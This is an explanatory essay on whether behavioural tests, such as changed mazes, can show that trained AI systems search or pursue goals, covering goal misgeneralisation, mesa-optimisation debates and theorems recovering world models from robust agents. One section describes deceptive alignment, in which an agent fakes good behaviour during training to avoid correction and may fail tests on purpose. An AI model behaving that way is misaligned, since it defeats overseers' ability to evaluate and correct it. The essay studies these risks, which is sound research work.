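In the maze on the left, all four policies go up four squares and then right four squares. They also agree in every other training maze. The corner is four squares up and four to the right of the start, so no route can take fewer than eight moves. The rule only goes up or right and never gets stuck, so it always takes exactly eight. If two routes are equally short, both searches prefer the one that goes up first, so they pick the same route as the rule.

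The engineers can now change the maze in three ways. They can move the cheese to the bottom-right corner and leave the walls alone. They can leave the cheese where it is and add the two walls shown on the right, which leave only one way through. That route takes 12 moves, going up the left side, along the top to the third square, down two, right two and up two. They can also make both changes.

| Policy | Training | Cheese moved | Walls added | Both changes |
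|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | Cheese in 8 moves | Goes to the empty corner | Stays at the start | Stays at the start |
| Rule | Cheese in 8 moves | Goes to the empty corner | Gets stuck in the top row | Gets stuck in the top row |
| Corner search | Cheese in 8 moves | Goes to the empty corner | Cheese in 12 moves | Goes to the empty corner |
| Cheese search | Cheese in 8 moves | Cheese in 4 moves | Cheese in 12 moves | Cheese in 12 moves |

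Let the score be 100 minus the number of moves to the cheese, or 0 if the agent never reaches it. With the cheese moved, the best possible score is 96, so the three policies that go to the empty corner have a regret of 96. If the objective is to reach the corner instead, those three have zero regret and the cheese search has a regret of 92. Moving the cheese therefore shows which objective fits the behaviour, but not whether anything searches, because the table, the rule and the corner search still make identical moves. Reaching the moved cheese would not show search either, because an agent that moves towards the cheese wherever the way is open would get there just as fast, by going right along the bottom row.

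The added walls separate the searches from the simpler policies. Both searches have zero regret, while the table and the rule have a regret of 88. Zero regret also rules out every other policy that only goes up and right, because the way through includes two moves down. But this maze can't distinguish the two searches from each other, because the cheese is back in its usual corner. Only the maze with both changes separates all four policies in one run.

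Hubinger's example on AXRP also combines two changes. Engineers train an agent on small mazes with a green arrow at the end, then put it in larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. Where the agent goes shows whether it was heading for the arrow or the end, but only if it can cope with larger mazes. Researchers have since run similar tests on real trained networks by moving the cheese in a maze.

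### Objectives invented afterwards

An observer could object that the rule did not fail when it stopped in the top row, because it was aiming for that square. Like the bottle cap, the rule cannot fail if its objective is to behave exactly as it does. This is a serious problem for any test based on regret. If an observer infers the objective from all of a system's behaviour, the system cannot fail at that objective, and there is no difference between losing a skill and having the wrong goal.

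One remedy is to require predictions beforehand. In a debate about trained agents' goals, the alignment researcher Alex Turner accepted that people can nearly always describe behaviour as maximising some reward once they have seen it. He asked instead how strongly each hypothesis had predicted the behaviour, compared with its rivals. The hypothesis that an agent has learned some goal that fits its training does poorly by this standard. An enormous number of goals fit, and most have nothing to do with cheese, so the hypothesis predicts almost nothing about what the agent will do in a new maze.

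An experimenter who writes down "the shortest route to the cheese" in advance, along with how ties are broken, has predicted specific moves in every layout that has a way through. There are 2^23, or 8,388,608, layouts in total, because each of the 23 squares other than the start and the top-right corner can be open or closed. With the objective invented for the rule, the experimenter can't predict any moves until someone has watched the agent or worked out its moves from the rule itself.

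Another remedy is to allow only objectives that are simpler to state than the policy they explain. Matthew Barnett argues for this in the discussion of his post *malign generalization without internal search* (2020). He writes that one could describe a calculator as maximising the probability of printing whatever its source code makes it print, but that one might as well read the source code. He also imagines a person instructed to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails, and thinks it unnatural to describe this person as maximising a single objective. Hubinger replied that objectives made of separate pieces are quite natural and not hard to interpret. A simplicity limit needs an agreed cut-off, which they did not have. Predictions made beforehand are a better safeguard, since people can score them without agreeing on how complicated an objective may be.

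### A table with every answer

A different objection is that even correct predictions may show nothing about mechanism. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block considers two systems that behave alike in every actual and possible situation but process information differently. His well-known example is a machine that can hold a conversation. Its makers imagine every possible hour-long conversation and store those in which the machine's side sounds sensible. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It would pass any hour-long test, on any subject, by looking up its replies.

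Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing behind it. A reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that Block's machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. This disagreement doesn't affect the question of search. A table that covered every situation would do functional search perfectly, because functional search is a kind of behaviour, but it would not do literal search, which is a kind of mechanism.

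In a small maze, such a table is practical. With 8,388,608 layouts and at most 24 squares in each where the agent needs a move, a complete table for cheese in the top-right corner has about 200 million entries. At two bits per move, it takes up about 50 megabytes, which fits easily on a phone. A grid of 15 by 15 squares has about 10^67 layouts, so a complete table is as impractical as the one for road closures. Even there, a network with perfect results could be using a rule rather than searching.

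Something must also produce the table's entries. In Block's story, people worked them out in advance. For the maze, a program would have to solve every layout. A network that had only memorised its training mazes would have no entries for the mazes with added walls, even on the small grid. The complete table is a good argument that behaviour can't logically prove search, but a much weaker reason to suspect that a trained network passed a new test by memory, unless something in its training could have supplied the answer.

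### When a system that searches fails

A system that searches can still fail the tests described so far, even though failure was taken as a sign that a system doesn't search. The map-reader certainly searches, but she would also stop at the closed bridge if nobody had told her about it.

*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) describes an agent that certainly searched, because it had a built-in procedure that used a learned model to predict the consequences of moves. In both familiar and unfamiliar mazes, more search helped very slightly up to 125 simulated continuations, and then performance dropped sharply. The researchers attribute the drop to prediction errors that build up over longer sequences. If a model predicts each step correctly 98 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it gets ten steps in a row right about 82 per cent of the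 time, but fifty in a row only about 36 per cent. The errors did even more damage when the search didn't use learned habits to choose which moves to explore, because those habits kept it closer to situations that the model could predict.

A system can also fail because it misreads the situation. When Shah and colleagues turned the sphere-visiting agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This shows only that the agent needs its view the right way up, which would be true whether it plans or relies on habits. Here the agent's skills failed, whereas when it followed the wrong partner, it used them competently to do the wrong thing.

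To separate capability from goal more carefully, Shah and colleagues suggest counting a system as capable of a task if it needs only a little further tuning to do the task well, compared with learning it from scratch. The system's behaviour without any tuning then shows its goal. They call this definition provisional. Tuning changes the network, so success afterwards may come partly from something the tuning added. A cleaner test for search is often to correct the system's information instead, by giving it an accurate map and seeing whether it now finds the detour. If it still fails in an easy maze, a faulty map is no longer a good explanation.

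### A broader rule can pass

The detour excluded one rule, but a slightly longer rule passes. Suppose the agent goes up where it can and otherwise right, but once it finds both ways closed, it follows the wall from then on, keeping it on its left. In training, both ways are never closed before it reaches the cheese, so it makes the same moves as the other four policies. With the walls added, it gets to the blocked square in the top row, turns down and follows the wall to the cheese, which it reaches in 12 moves with zero regret and without comparing any routes.

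An agent following this rule reaches the cheese even when it has been moved. It arrives at the empty corner, finds both ways closed and follows the wall down the right-hand side to the cheese, taking 12 moves instead of 4. With both changes it takes 16 moves instead of 12. An experimenter who recorded only whether the agent got the cheese would count three successes out of three. The regret is 8, 0 and 4, so counting moves would reveal the rule in two of the mazes. In *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, Barnett similarly points out that an agent in many mazes could follow a wall until it saw a key and then look only a step or two ahead.

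A better test would target the new rule. A larger maze could have a dead-end passage on the left, ten squares deep, that would add 20 moves to a wall-follower's route, or a free-standing block that it would circle forever. Somebody could then invent a rule that handles those too. Each test can only exclude rules that somebody has thought of, and the experimenter has to state which rules it excludes.

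The evidence can still be strong within that limit. Suppose a search would take a near-best route in 95 per cent of new mazes, and the best rule anyone has proposed would do so in 40 per cent. Ten successes in ten independent mazes would then favour the search over that rule by (0.95/0.40)^10, or about 5,700 to one. Those successes would not exclude a rule that also succeeds 95 per cent of the time. A system that used such a rule would do functional search, like the taxi driver, and more mazes of the same kind would not show whether it also does literal search.

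At that point an investigator has to look inside the system, though unfamiliar inputs can still help by leading to specific predictions about what happens there. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies an agent trained on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The researchers showed the network levels that did not contain the agent. It could not affect these levels, so its moves could not show anything. But if it plans by searching for ways to connect boxes with targets, it should at least try to do so in any level that has both. In some of these levels the network's internal activity did appear to form a plan, although the plan sometimes disappeared after many steps. The researchers took this as evidence of a learned search procedure.

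### What counts as unfamiliar

Whether an input lies outside the training distribution depends on how one describes that distribution. The training mazes can be described as "five-by-five mazes with cheese in the top-right corner" or as "mazes in which going up and right never leads to a dead end", and both descriptions are true of every training maze. The maze with two more walls fits only the first description, so it lies outside the distribution only under the second.

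In one experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent in a simple game earned reward by collecting apples and lost reward when monsters attacked it. It could also collect shields for protection. Training games lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present, so collecting shields made sense. The researchers then let the games run for 200 steps. Later in these games, the agent had often destroyed all the monsters, but it kept collecting shields even though this meant collecting fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step games did not have this problem. The rules were the same throughout, and the agent created the unfamiliar situation itself by destroying the monsters.

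The same researchers gave Gopher, a large language model, ten worked examples in which it had to ask a user for the values of exactly two unknown variables and then calculate an expression. Gopher also did well on expressions with one or three unknowns, but when given 6 + 2, which has none, it asked the user what 6 was. A rule such as "ask at least one question before answering" explains this failure. Unfamiliarity alone does not, because expressions with one or three unknowns were also missing from the examples.

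An experimenter who calls a test off-distribution should also name the feature that training held constant and say what each rival mechanism would do when that feature changes. Nobody can do this for every feature. Shah and colleagues mention two that an AI system's training may never have varied, the absence of a major world war and the ready supply of clean water in rich countries. Training on more varied situations removes some ambiguities, but only in features that the developers thought to vary.

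### Systems that recognise a test

Whether the system is being tested is an especially hard feature to vary. Shah and colleagues imagine two very capable systems. One does its task as the designers intended. The other has a different goal but knows that people will shut it down if it behaves badly, so it behaves exactly like the first during training. Hubinger and colleagues call this *deceptive alignment*. In their example, an agent wants to reach green arrows but understands that training rewards it for reaching the end of the maze. It goes to the end during training so that its goal isn't changed, then heads for the arrows once nobody can correct it.

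If such a system mistakes an experiment for more training, the experimenter will draw the wrong conclusion about its objective, even from a well-designed maze. The system could also do badly on purpose, so failure would be weak evidence about its abilities. Success is harder to fake, because a system cannot find a short route through a complicated new maze without some way of finding one, whatever its motives. The objection therefore weakens conclusions about goals, and conclusions drawn from failure, much more than it weakens the conclusion that a system with low regret does functional search.

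Different behaviour inside and outside tests would also not prove that a system plans. A lookup table could contain one set of moves for dates before January and another for later dates. Someone who discovered the change in behaviour would still have to find out what controls it.

### Search or generalisation

Although behaviour leaves so much open about the mechanism, Hubinger thinks safety researchers should still define their problem by mechanism. One reason is that a search goes through many options and keeps the few that meet some criterion, so that criterion strongly influences what the system does. He also expects training to produce search, because search is a relatively simple procedure that generalises well, and he wants a definition that lets people examine that expectation.

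Barnett thinks the term "mesa-optimizer" is too narrow to cover the danger. He describes a small network that plays a game with keys and chests and learns to head for the nearest key, because this usually leads to reward. The network only applies a rule of thumb, but it can still go wrong where heading for keys no longer leads to reward. He prefers the term *malign generalisation*, which applies when a system trained for one thing does something else in use, with results so bad that people would rather it had failed completely.

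Other researchers asked Barnett for realistic cases of failure without search. His follow-up post describes a *switch-case agent*, which repeatedly identifies its situation from a list and carries out the actions stored for it. A simple one might steer a spacecraft to red ground because its landing pads were red in training. A powerful one could call on subroutines that prove theorems or compute the fastest route to Paris. A reader objected that computing a route is itself a search. Barnett answered that the fault lies in the outer program, which chooses the wrong subroutine without searching. Hubinger replied that a system still needs optimisation to have abilities robust enough for serious harm, though he remained "pretty uncertain about that".

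Rohin Shah sides with Barnett, and *Goal Misgeneralization*, on which Shah is first author, defines its terms accordingly. A system's behaviour is consistent with a goal in some setting if the system performs the corresponding task well there, whether or not anything inside it represents the goal. Shah also worried about the remedies that a narrow definition encourages. Researchers who assume that a network contains an explicit objective may build tools to find it and check that it is the right one, but these tools would not work on a dangerous system without one.

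A co-author of the 2019 paper responded to Barnett by separating two of the paper's claims. The co-author was happy to drop the first, that trained agents are well described as optimizers. The second is that an agent's own goals can differ from the reward that shaped it, which doesn't require any particular view of what goals are. But the co-author did not want to describe the problem only as bad generalisation, and expected that solving it would take a definite theory of how agents work.

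A system may also search only some of the time. One reader compared three prisoners. The first thinks about escape all day, the second for an hour a day, and the third not at all, though he would walk through an open door. If the prison has five independent layers of security that each work 90 per cent of the time, it has a 99.999 per cent chance of holding the third prisoner. Either of the others might find a way to make all five layers fail at once. The second prisoner resembles the third for 23 hours a day, but the guards should treat him like the first. This is a good reply to the argument that people are not optimizers because they act mostly from habit, since a small amount of planning may be enough to cause harm.

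*Clarifying mesa-optimization* goes further and questions whether search is a yes-or-no matter. It compares a network to a chess grandmaster who has one second to move. The grandmaster has no time to explore possible continuations, but years of doing so have shaped the habits that produce the move. On this view, networks contain a messy mix of heuristics with some search-like parts, which become more capable as models do, so there would be no clear moment when a network starts to search.

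According to *Re-Define Intent Alignment?*, Hubinger's approach assumes that the worst behaviour will be intentional, meaning that it comes from a wrong objective, so getting the objective right will also get the behaviour right. People who speak of generalisation rely less on this assumption. Their vocabulary seems better for reporting experiments, because anyone can observe that an agent kept its skill and went to the wrong place, but not that it searched for the wrong thing. It is less useful for prediction. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their account shows that training can lead to either an intended or an unintended goal, but not which one to expect. By contrast, someone who had established that an agent runs the corner search could predict where it would go in all 8,388,608 layouts without trying any of them.

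## Theorems that infer internal models from success under change

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions began to have different effects. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent in this sense, because it would set other prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to them. A rock of exactly the right size can block a pipe as well as a valve can, but it is not an agent, because it would do nothing different if the pipe were wider.

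### Agents as systems that adapt

In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Going right gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and going left 30 per cent, so the mouse goes right.

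A clockwork toy that always rolls to the right would do equally well. But if the experimenters start putting the cheese on the left nine times in ten, the mouse will start going left once it learns this, while the toy will keep rolling right. Agency is therefore a claim about counterfactual behaviour, meaning behaviour in conditions that may never occur, so watching the mouse on ordinary days cannot establish it. The mouse also has to find out about the change before it can adapt, just as the map-reader had to know that the bridge was closed.

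Similar experiments can show what the mouse wants. The mouse stops adjusting to changes in the ice when getting the cheese no longer depends on where it ends up, which shows that it cares about its position only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that a procedure built on such experiments correctly identifies the agents in a system and their objectives. The proof assumes, among other things, that every agent responds optimally to every change.

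Oddly, the definition generally excludes trained systems. If somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat won't adapt, so it isn't an agent. The thermostat together with its designers is one, because they would have built it differently if they had known. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. The training process is an agent because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy generally isn't, because it is frozen.

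This depends on where one draws the line between a policy and its inputs. The cheese search in the maze example is frozen too, but it takes the walls as input and picks another route when they change. One can call that adaptation or a single fixed policy responding to different inputs. Either way, adapting doesn't require search. The mouse's best choice is to go right if the two probabilities are both above or both below one half, and left if only one is above. A mouse born with that rule would pass every test in this example without comparing outcomes.

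### Scoring a hypothesis about a goal

Being an agent in this sense is a yes-or-no matter. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure with degrees, based on how well the hypothesis that a system pursues an objective U predicts what it does. The hypothesis is that the system favours actions with a higher expected score and is otherwise as random as possible, which is why they call the measure maximum entropy goal-directedness. For a single choice, one can write it like this:

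```
goal-directedness = max over β of the average of log2( P_β(action) / P_uniform(action) )
```

P_β is the probability that the hypothesis assigns to the action the system took, β is how strongly the system favours better actions, and P_uniform is the probability of that action under a blind guess. A mouse that always heads for the likelier side scores 1 bit, because the hypothesis assigns its choice a probability close to 1, compared with one half under a blind guess. A mouse that heads for that side 80 per cent of the time scores about 0.28 bits, and one that wanders at random scores 0.

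The clockwork toy also scores 1 bit when the likelier side is always the right-hand one. If the likelier side varies from trial to trial and the mouse can see which it is, the mouse still scores 1 bit but the toy scores zero. So the measure distinguishes the mouse from the toy only if conditions vary across the observations.

It also needs a safeguard against objectives invented after the behaviour is observed. MacDermott and colleagues let the observer consider only objectives that depend on states of the world, not on the system's own actions. This excludes "go up, then right" as an objective for the rule in the maze. It still allows "be on the square where the agent got stuck", so an observer would have to check whether the objective also predicts moves in other mazes.

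The measure depends only on behaviour, so a table and a search that choose the same actions get the same score. MacDermott and colleagues hope to extend it to objectives defined over a network's internal activity. The observer must also know how actions lead to outcomes in order to calculate the expected scores being compared. In the theorems about world models, the observer instead knows the objective and infers from the system's choices how its world behaves.

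### Reading a probability from a choice of road

Suppose a program drives in a simulated city where an observer controls the weather. The ring road always takes 30 minutes. The bridge takes 20 minutes without a jam and 50 with one. The observer knows these times but not how often rain leads to a jam. The observer tries to infer this from the program's choices.

When it rains, the program takes the bridge. This shows only that the chance of a jam is at most one in three, because at one in three both roads take 30 minutes on average. So the observer makes the bridge less attractive. Before each trip, the program learns that with probability q it will be an ordinary rainy day, and that otherwise a lorry will have broken down and the bridge will certainly be jammed. If q is 1 the program takes the bridge, and if q is 0 it takes the ring road. If it always makes the best choice and switches at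 q = 5/6, both roads must be equally good on average at that point:

```
(5/6) × (10 − 30p) = (1/6) × 20
p = 0.2
```

Here p is the chance of a jam in rain, 10 − 30p is the average number of minutes the bridge saves on an ordinary rainy day, and 20 is the number of minutes it loses when a jam is certain. The observer can then make the weather dry and repeat the procedure. If the program now switches at 20/27, or about 0.74, the chance of a jam in dry weather is 0.1. Since the observer set the weather, the difference between this chance and p shows that rain causes jams and doesn't merely coincide with them.

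The observer can still estimate p if the program is imperfect. If its choices take at most one minute longer on average than the best choice, it can switch anywhere between 19/24 and 21/24, and the observer's estimate of p will be between 0.16 and 0.24. If they take up to two minutes longer, the estimate will be between 0.11 and 0.27, a range about twice as wide.

The observer has to be right about the program's objective. If the program treated a jam as a 30-minute delay instead of a 20-minute one, the same switch at 5/6 would mean p was 0.1.

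### From changed conditions to a causal model

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) uses switching points like these to prove a general theorem. The theorem covers an agent that makes one decision, which does not alter anything else that affects its score. The driving program meets this condition because its choice of road doesn't change the weather or the traffic. An agent in a maze doesn't meet it, because every move changes where the agent is. Richens and Everitt expect they could extend the result to such cases. They also assume that no single choice is best in every environment.

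The demanding assumption concerns the changes. An experimenter may set any variable in the environment to a fixed value, or transform it without reference to the others, and may mix such changes at random. The agent knows which change has taken place and must do well after every one of them. If σ stands for a change and δ for the regret it allows, the result is roughly this:

```
if     expected score of the agent's choice ≥ expected score of the best choice − δ,  for every σ,
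then   | P'(v | causes of v) − P(v | causes of v) | ≤ γ(δ),  for every variable v that affects the score
```

P is the true probability, P' is the probability the observer recovers, and γ is an error that is zero for a perfect agent and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. The observer also learns which variables cause which, but can miss weaker connections if the agent has some regret.

One example is a doctor who moves to a new ward, where the patients have all had a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. If the doctor can still judge each patient's risk well after any such move, without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another.

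The theorem holds for almost all environments, but not all. For example, if rain made journey times more variable without changing their average, it would never affect which road was best, so no one could infer rain's effect on journey times from the program's choices.

Conversely, someone with the causal model can work out the best choice for any objective that depends on the same variables, and an approximate model is enough to choose with little regret. Richens and Everitt therefore call the agent's policy "informationally equivalent" to an approximate causal model.

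The objection that the assumption already contains the conclusion has some merit, because an agent that does well after every possible change has in effect answered every question about what causes what. No real system is known to be so robust. Still, the result isn't trivial, because the agent's choices alone reveal causal relations between variables that it may never observe. The result is also more informative than Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem, which people often quote as proof that every good controller of a system must contain a model of it. Richens and Everitt point out that a policy can satisfy that theorem while ignoring the state of the system.

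### From many goals to a model of the world

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) vary the goals, rather than the environment, of an agent that takes many steps. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and that the probabilities of each action's outcomes never change. The agent sees the whole state and chooses its actions without randomness. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. The goal's depth, n, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent counts as competent up to depth n if its chance of achieving each goal up to that depth is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

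A robot on the mouse's ice, where a step goes the intended way with probability 0.75, can illustrate the proof. The robot can meet its goal in two ways. It can step left first and then succeed at most r times in ten attempts to step right from the middle square, or it can step right first and then succeed more than r times in ten such attempts. The robot can't influence how many attempts succeed, so the best it can do is choose the likelier alternative, and its first step shows which one it chose.

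The probability of seven or fewer successes is 0.47, and the probability of eight or fewer is 0.76. So a perfect robot starts with a right step for every r up to 7 and with a left step from 8 onwards. From this switch alone, an observer can tell that a step works with a probability between about 0.74 and 0.84. With a hundred attempts the robot switches at 75, which narrows the range to between about 0.744 and 0.754. A less competent robot, with δ = 0.1, could switch at 7 instead of 8 in the first test, because the worse choice at 7 still gives just over 90 per cent of the best chance.

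If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ the observer's estimate, the general bound is:

```
| P̂ − P | ≤ sqrt( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )
```

For the ice, where P is 0.75, it gives these maximum errors:

| Agent's chance of success, as a share of the best possible | Depth 11 | Depth 101 | Depth 10,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90 per cent | 0.20 | 0.065 | 0.0065 |
| At least 10 per cent | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.019 |

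An agent that is poor at very long tasks can reveal more than one that is good at shorter tasks. In 10,000 attempts, the share of successes is almost certain to be very close to 75 per cent. An agent that bet on 70 per cent or less would almost certainly lose, so even a low standard of competence rules out that bet.

The bound is less useful for rare events. If a transition happens once in a thousand tries, the observer's estimate from an agent with δ = 0.1 at depth 101 may be off by up to 0.0047, nearly five times the true probability. Richens and colleagues conclude that such an agent need not have learned about low-probability transitions at all. This gap matters for studying unfamiliar situations, because many of them involve transitions that were rare in training.

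Handling new goals also requires less knowledge than handling new environments. To plan for any goal, an agent needs to know how often rain and traffic jams occur together after each action, but not whether rain causes jams. It needs to know the causal relation if somebody may interfere with one of them.

### Short-sighted and random agents

At depth 1 the bound divides by zero and gives no information. Richens and colleagues prove that this isn't a weakness of their method, because even a perfect agent whose goals must come true immediately after its first action need not reveal anything about the probabilities. A robot whose goal is to be on the right-hand square at the next moment only has to know which action is more likely to put it there. An observer who sees it step right learns that stepping right is at least as likely to work as stepping left, but either probability could still be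 anything from 0 to 1.

The driving program also made just one decision, but it revealed exact probabilities because the observer could mix two situations in known proportions and knew how many minutes each outcome took. The observer has nothing comparable to adjust in the short-sighted robot's goals.

Richens and colleagues generated a random world with 20 states and 5 actions and trained an agent on records of random behaviour in it. The agent failed completely at some goals however much it was trained, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. They still recovered the world's transition probabilities from the agent with a low average error, which shrank as the agent learned to handle deeper goals. Low average regret may therefore be enough to recover a world model in practice, although this world was very small.

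*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that act at random. For random agents in a fully visible world, the proof requires δ to be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin to choose between "at most r" and "more than r" succeeds half the time. That is always at least half the best possible chance, yet the agent's first step reveals nothing. Below that limit, randomness makes the estimate less accurate, but the model can still be recovered because the agent has to favour the likelier alternative whenever the two probabilities differ enough.

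All these methods recover how the world works, which may differ from what the agent believes. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure returns the agent's own model, mistakes included, if we instead assume that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to that model. In the map-reader's case, it would return the old map, without the new one-way street. But this assumption presupposes that the agent has a model.

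### A model without a search

None of these theorems shows that the agent searches. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the agent's policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else. The driving program could have stored the number 5/6 and taken the bridge whenever q was higher. An observer can calculate from that number that rain causes a jam one time in five, but the program doesn't have to calculate this or compare the two journeys.

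The theorems exclude many simpler policies. A program that always took the bridge would have high regret once breakdowns became likely. Any policy that achieves low regret under all the required changes must reflect the relevant probabilities, whether it gets its answers from a search, a formula or a table.

A table could be realistic even though the number of possible goals grows extremely fast with depth, because the 2025 proof uses only about n goals for each probability the observer wants to know. The experimental world has at most 2,000 such probabilities (20 states × 5 actions × 20 next states). With 50 goals for each, a table would need 100,000 first moves and 400 entries for getting from any state to any other. After its first move, the agent would only have to return to the right state and repeat the right action. Cifuentes also reduces the number of goals an agent must handle, from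 doubly exponential in depth to exponential. A theorem that requires fewer goals covers more agents, but a table can also satisfy its requirements more easily.

Someone could extract all 2,000 probabilities from such a table and use them to plan for any other goal in that world. The table would have no entry for the new goal, so all the search would happen in the planning program.

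## Whether training favours search or rules of thumb

A table, a formula and a search can all satisfy the theorems about world models, so which of them a real network contains depends on what training tends to produce. In 2019 the main reason to expect search was that it is compact. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, argued that one search procedure can replace a long list of behaviours, so a training process that is biased towards simple solutions will tend to find it.

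### The compression argument

Their example is a program that must output the route through one long, complicated maze. It can store every turn, or it can store a general path-finding method and apply it to this maze. Suppose each junction on the route offers two ways on, so each turn takes one bit to store, and the path-finding method takes 2,000 bits. The list of turns is then a tenth as long as the method if the route has 200 junctions, and ten times as long if it has 20,000. For the longer route, a training process that selected the shortest program would produce the path-finder, which could solve every other maze too, although the training data contained only one.

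A method can be much shorter than a list of answers only if the cases share a structure. Chess has an enormous number of positions, but exploring the promising continuations works in all of them. If somebody labels photographs at random, no method of reproducing the labels is much shorter than the list itself.

Training favours simple solutions in some ways. Engineers often add a penalty for complexity, and networks tend to fit simple functions to their data even without one. A network of limited size can also do more if it doesn't use up capacity on long lists. But none of this is quite the same as favouring short programs, and critics later focused on that difference.

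Hubinger and colleagues also argue from the variety of situations a network faces. Training can put its effort into rules of thumb for particular situations, or into a search that the network runs in every situation. Measured in bits of optimization, each situation then receives:

```
bits per situation = (P − f(x)) / N + x
```

Suppose training can supply a total of P = 10,000 bits, divided equally among N situations. Building a search that supplies x = 20 bits each time it runs uses f(x) = 4,000 of them, leaving 6,000 for rules of thumb. With 10 situations, a network that has only rules of thumb gets 1,000 bits in each, while one that also searches gets 620. With 1,000 situations, the first gets 10 bits in each and the second gets 26. The network that searches gets more bits per situation once there are more than 200 situations.

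This is a toy model, as its inventors say, and it assumes that every situation needs a completely different policy, which is rarely true. A driver who learns to avoid the city centre at five o'clock improves thousands of journeys with one rule. The more widely such rules apply, the more varied the situations must be before search is worthwhile.

The same work gives reasons to doubt that training favours search. Gradient descent would have to build a search procedure through small improvements, and a half-built one may be useless. For example, a network that can generate routes but can't yet score them gains nothing from generating them. Hubinger and colleagues also expected most networks of the time to be collections of finely tuned heuristics, because developers used far more computation to train a network than to run it. They suggested that a penalty on running time would make search less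 likely, since it would favour networks for which training had done the work in advance.

### The reply from fixed computation

Vendrov develops the point about running time in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*. A program can be short but very slow. His extreme example is bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it at random until it happens to be in order. It takes very few lines of code, but it needs about 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten items. A slightly longer program that inserts one item at a time in its proper place needs at most 45 comparisons.

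Programmers often choose the short program because their own time costs more than the computer's. With gradient descent, however, engineers fix the amount of computation beforehand, and training adjusts the weights to get the best approximate answer within that limit. Vendrov imagines at most 50 sequential steps, each with 100 million multiplications and additions. Any computation the network uses to compare options is unavailable for a better direct policy, so Vendrov thinks training is more likely to produce a diffuse bundle of heuristics than a search.

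The argument that training favours rules of thumb is strongest when the network has little computation available. A network with computation to spare loses nothing by searching, and a set of rules of thumb may stop improving long before it uses all the computation available.

One reader defended a different form of the compression argument. Training starts from random weights, and simple behaviours may occupy more of the space of possible weights than complicated ones, because they leave more details free to vary. Gradient descent would then tend to find behaviours with short descriptions without measuring their length. Vendrov replied with the example of a model that is a single square grid of numbers. For almost every random grid, the shortest way to describe what it computes is to list its numbers, so simple behaviours occupy practically none of the space. The reader had already conceded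 that the claim fails for some kinds of model. Neither of them showed which case a large neural network resembles.

Vendrov makes an exception for randomised mazes, which have few regularities to exploit. Heuristics save little computation there, so a preference for simplicity could make training favour search. He says tight limits on description length could do the same. Evolution works under such a limit because the plan for a brain has to fit in a much smaller genome, whereas gradient descent sets each weight directly. Future training methods might bring the limit back, for instance if many distant computers had to train one network together over slow connections. Vendrov's argument also doesn't apply to control. He thinks training may well produce a system that, like a thermostat, represents a desired outcome and steers towards it.

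### Heuristics that serve many goals

Wentworth had two answers, which Vendrov acknowledges in a note added to his post. The first is that many heuristics are general. "Main roads are usually faster" helps a driver reach almost any destination. The second is that there are general ways of inventing heuristics, such as dropping one of the problem's constraints. If a traveller ignores the walls of a maze, the straight-line distance to the exit is easy to calculate, and no real route can be shorter. A search that uses such heuristics avoids most of the work of listing and scoring routes, so Vendrov's objection to brute force is much weaker against it.

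The other answer is that search problems contain smaller search problems. Someone planning a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle may first look for a route to Sacramento, which the same method can find. Once a network has the method, it can reuse it for every part of the journey.

This argument is good for computer programs, which can store a procedure once and call it repeatedly, but weaker for a network that has to answer in one pass. Each layer has its own weights and runs once, so a network that needs the same procedure at two successive stages has to learn it twice, in different layers. This repetition makes search less compact than it is in a program.

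### A mixture without a single objective

Rohin Shah also thinks search is less efficient than heuristics, and has suggested that heuristics alone could reach any level of performance on realistic tasks. A reader replied with an artificial game in which two players take turns adding the letter A or B to a string. After each turn, a computer replaces the string with its hash, a code that changes unpredictably with any change to the input. The first player wins if the code starts with a 1 after ten turns. No rule of thumb seems able to tell a good letter from a bad one, so a player has to work through the possible continuations.

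Shah accepted the example but said he meant realistic tasks, which he didn't yet know how to define. Even this game requires search only if the starting string varies. If the string always starts empty, there are only 1,023 positions in which a player has to move, and a small table can cover them all.

The disagreement matters because the 2019 account of the danger assumes that a system has two separate parts, an objective and the ability to pursue it. Shah expects that systems could cope with new domains without this division. They would rely on heuristics, perhaps with some search among them, and no single objective would predict their behaviour outside the training distribution. He compares them to people, who may want a family for years and then decide to devote their lives to public service instead. He says that such systems could be more dangerous because their objectives might change.

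His opponent described a child who solves new logic puzzles by trial and error and familiar ones on sight. This is a good reason to expect mixtures of search and rules of thumb, but it doesn't settle whether such a mixture has one objective. The child wants to solve the puzzle in both cases, while the person who gives up the idea of a family seems to have changed what they want.

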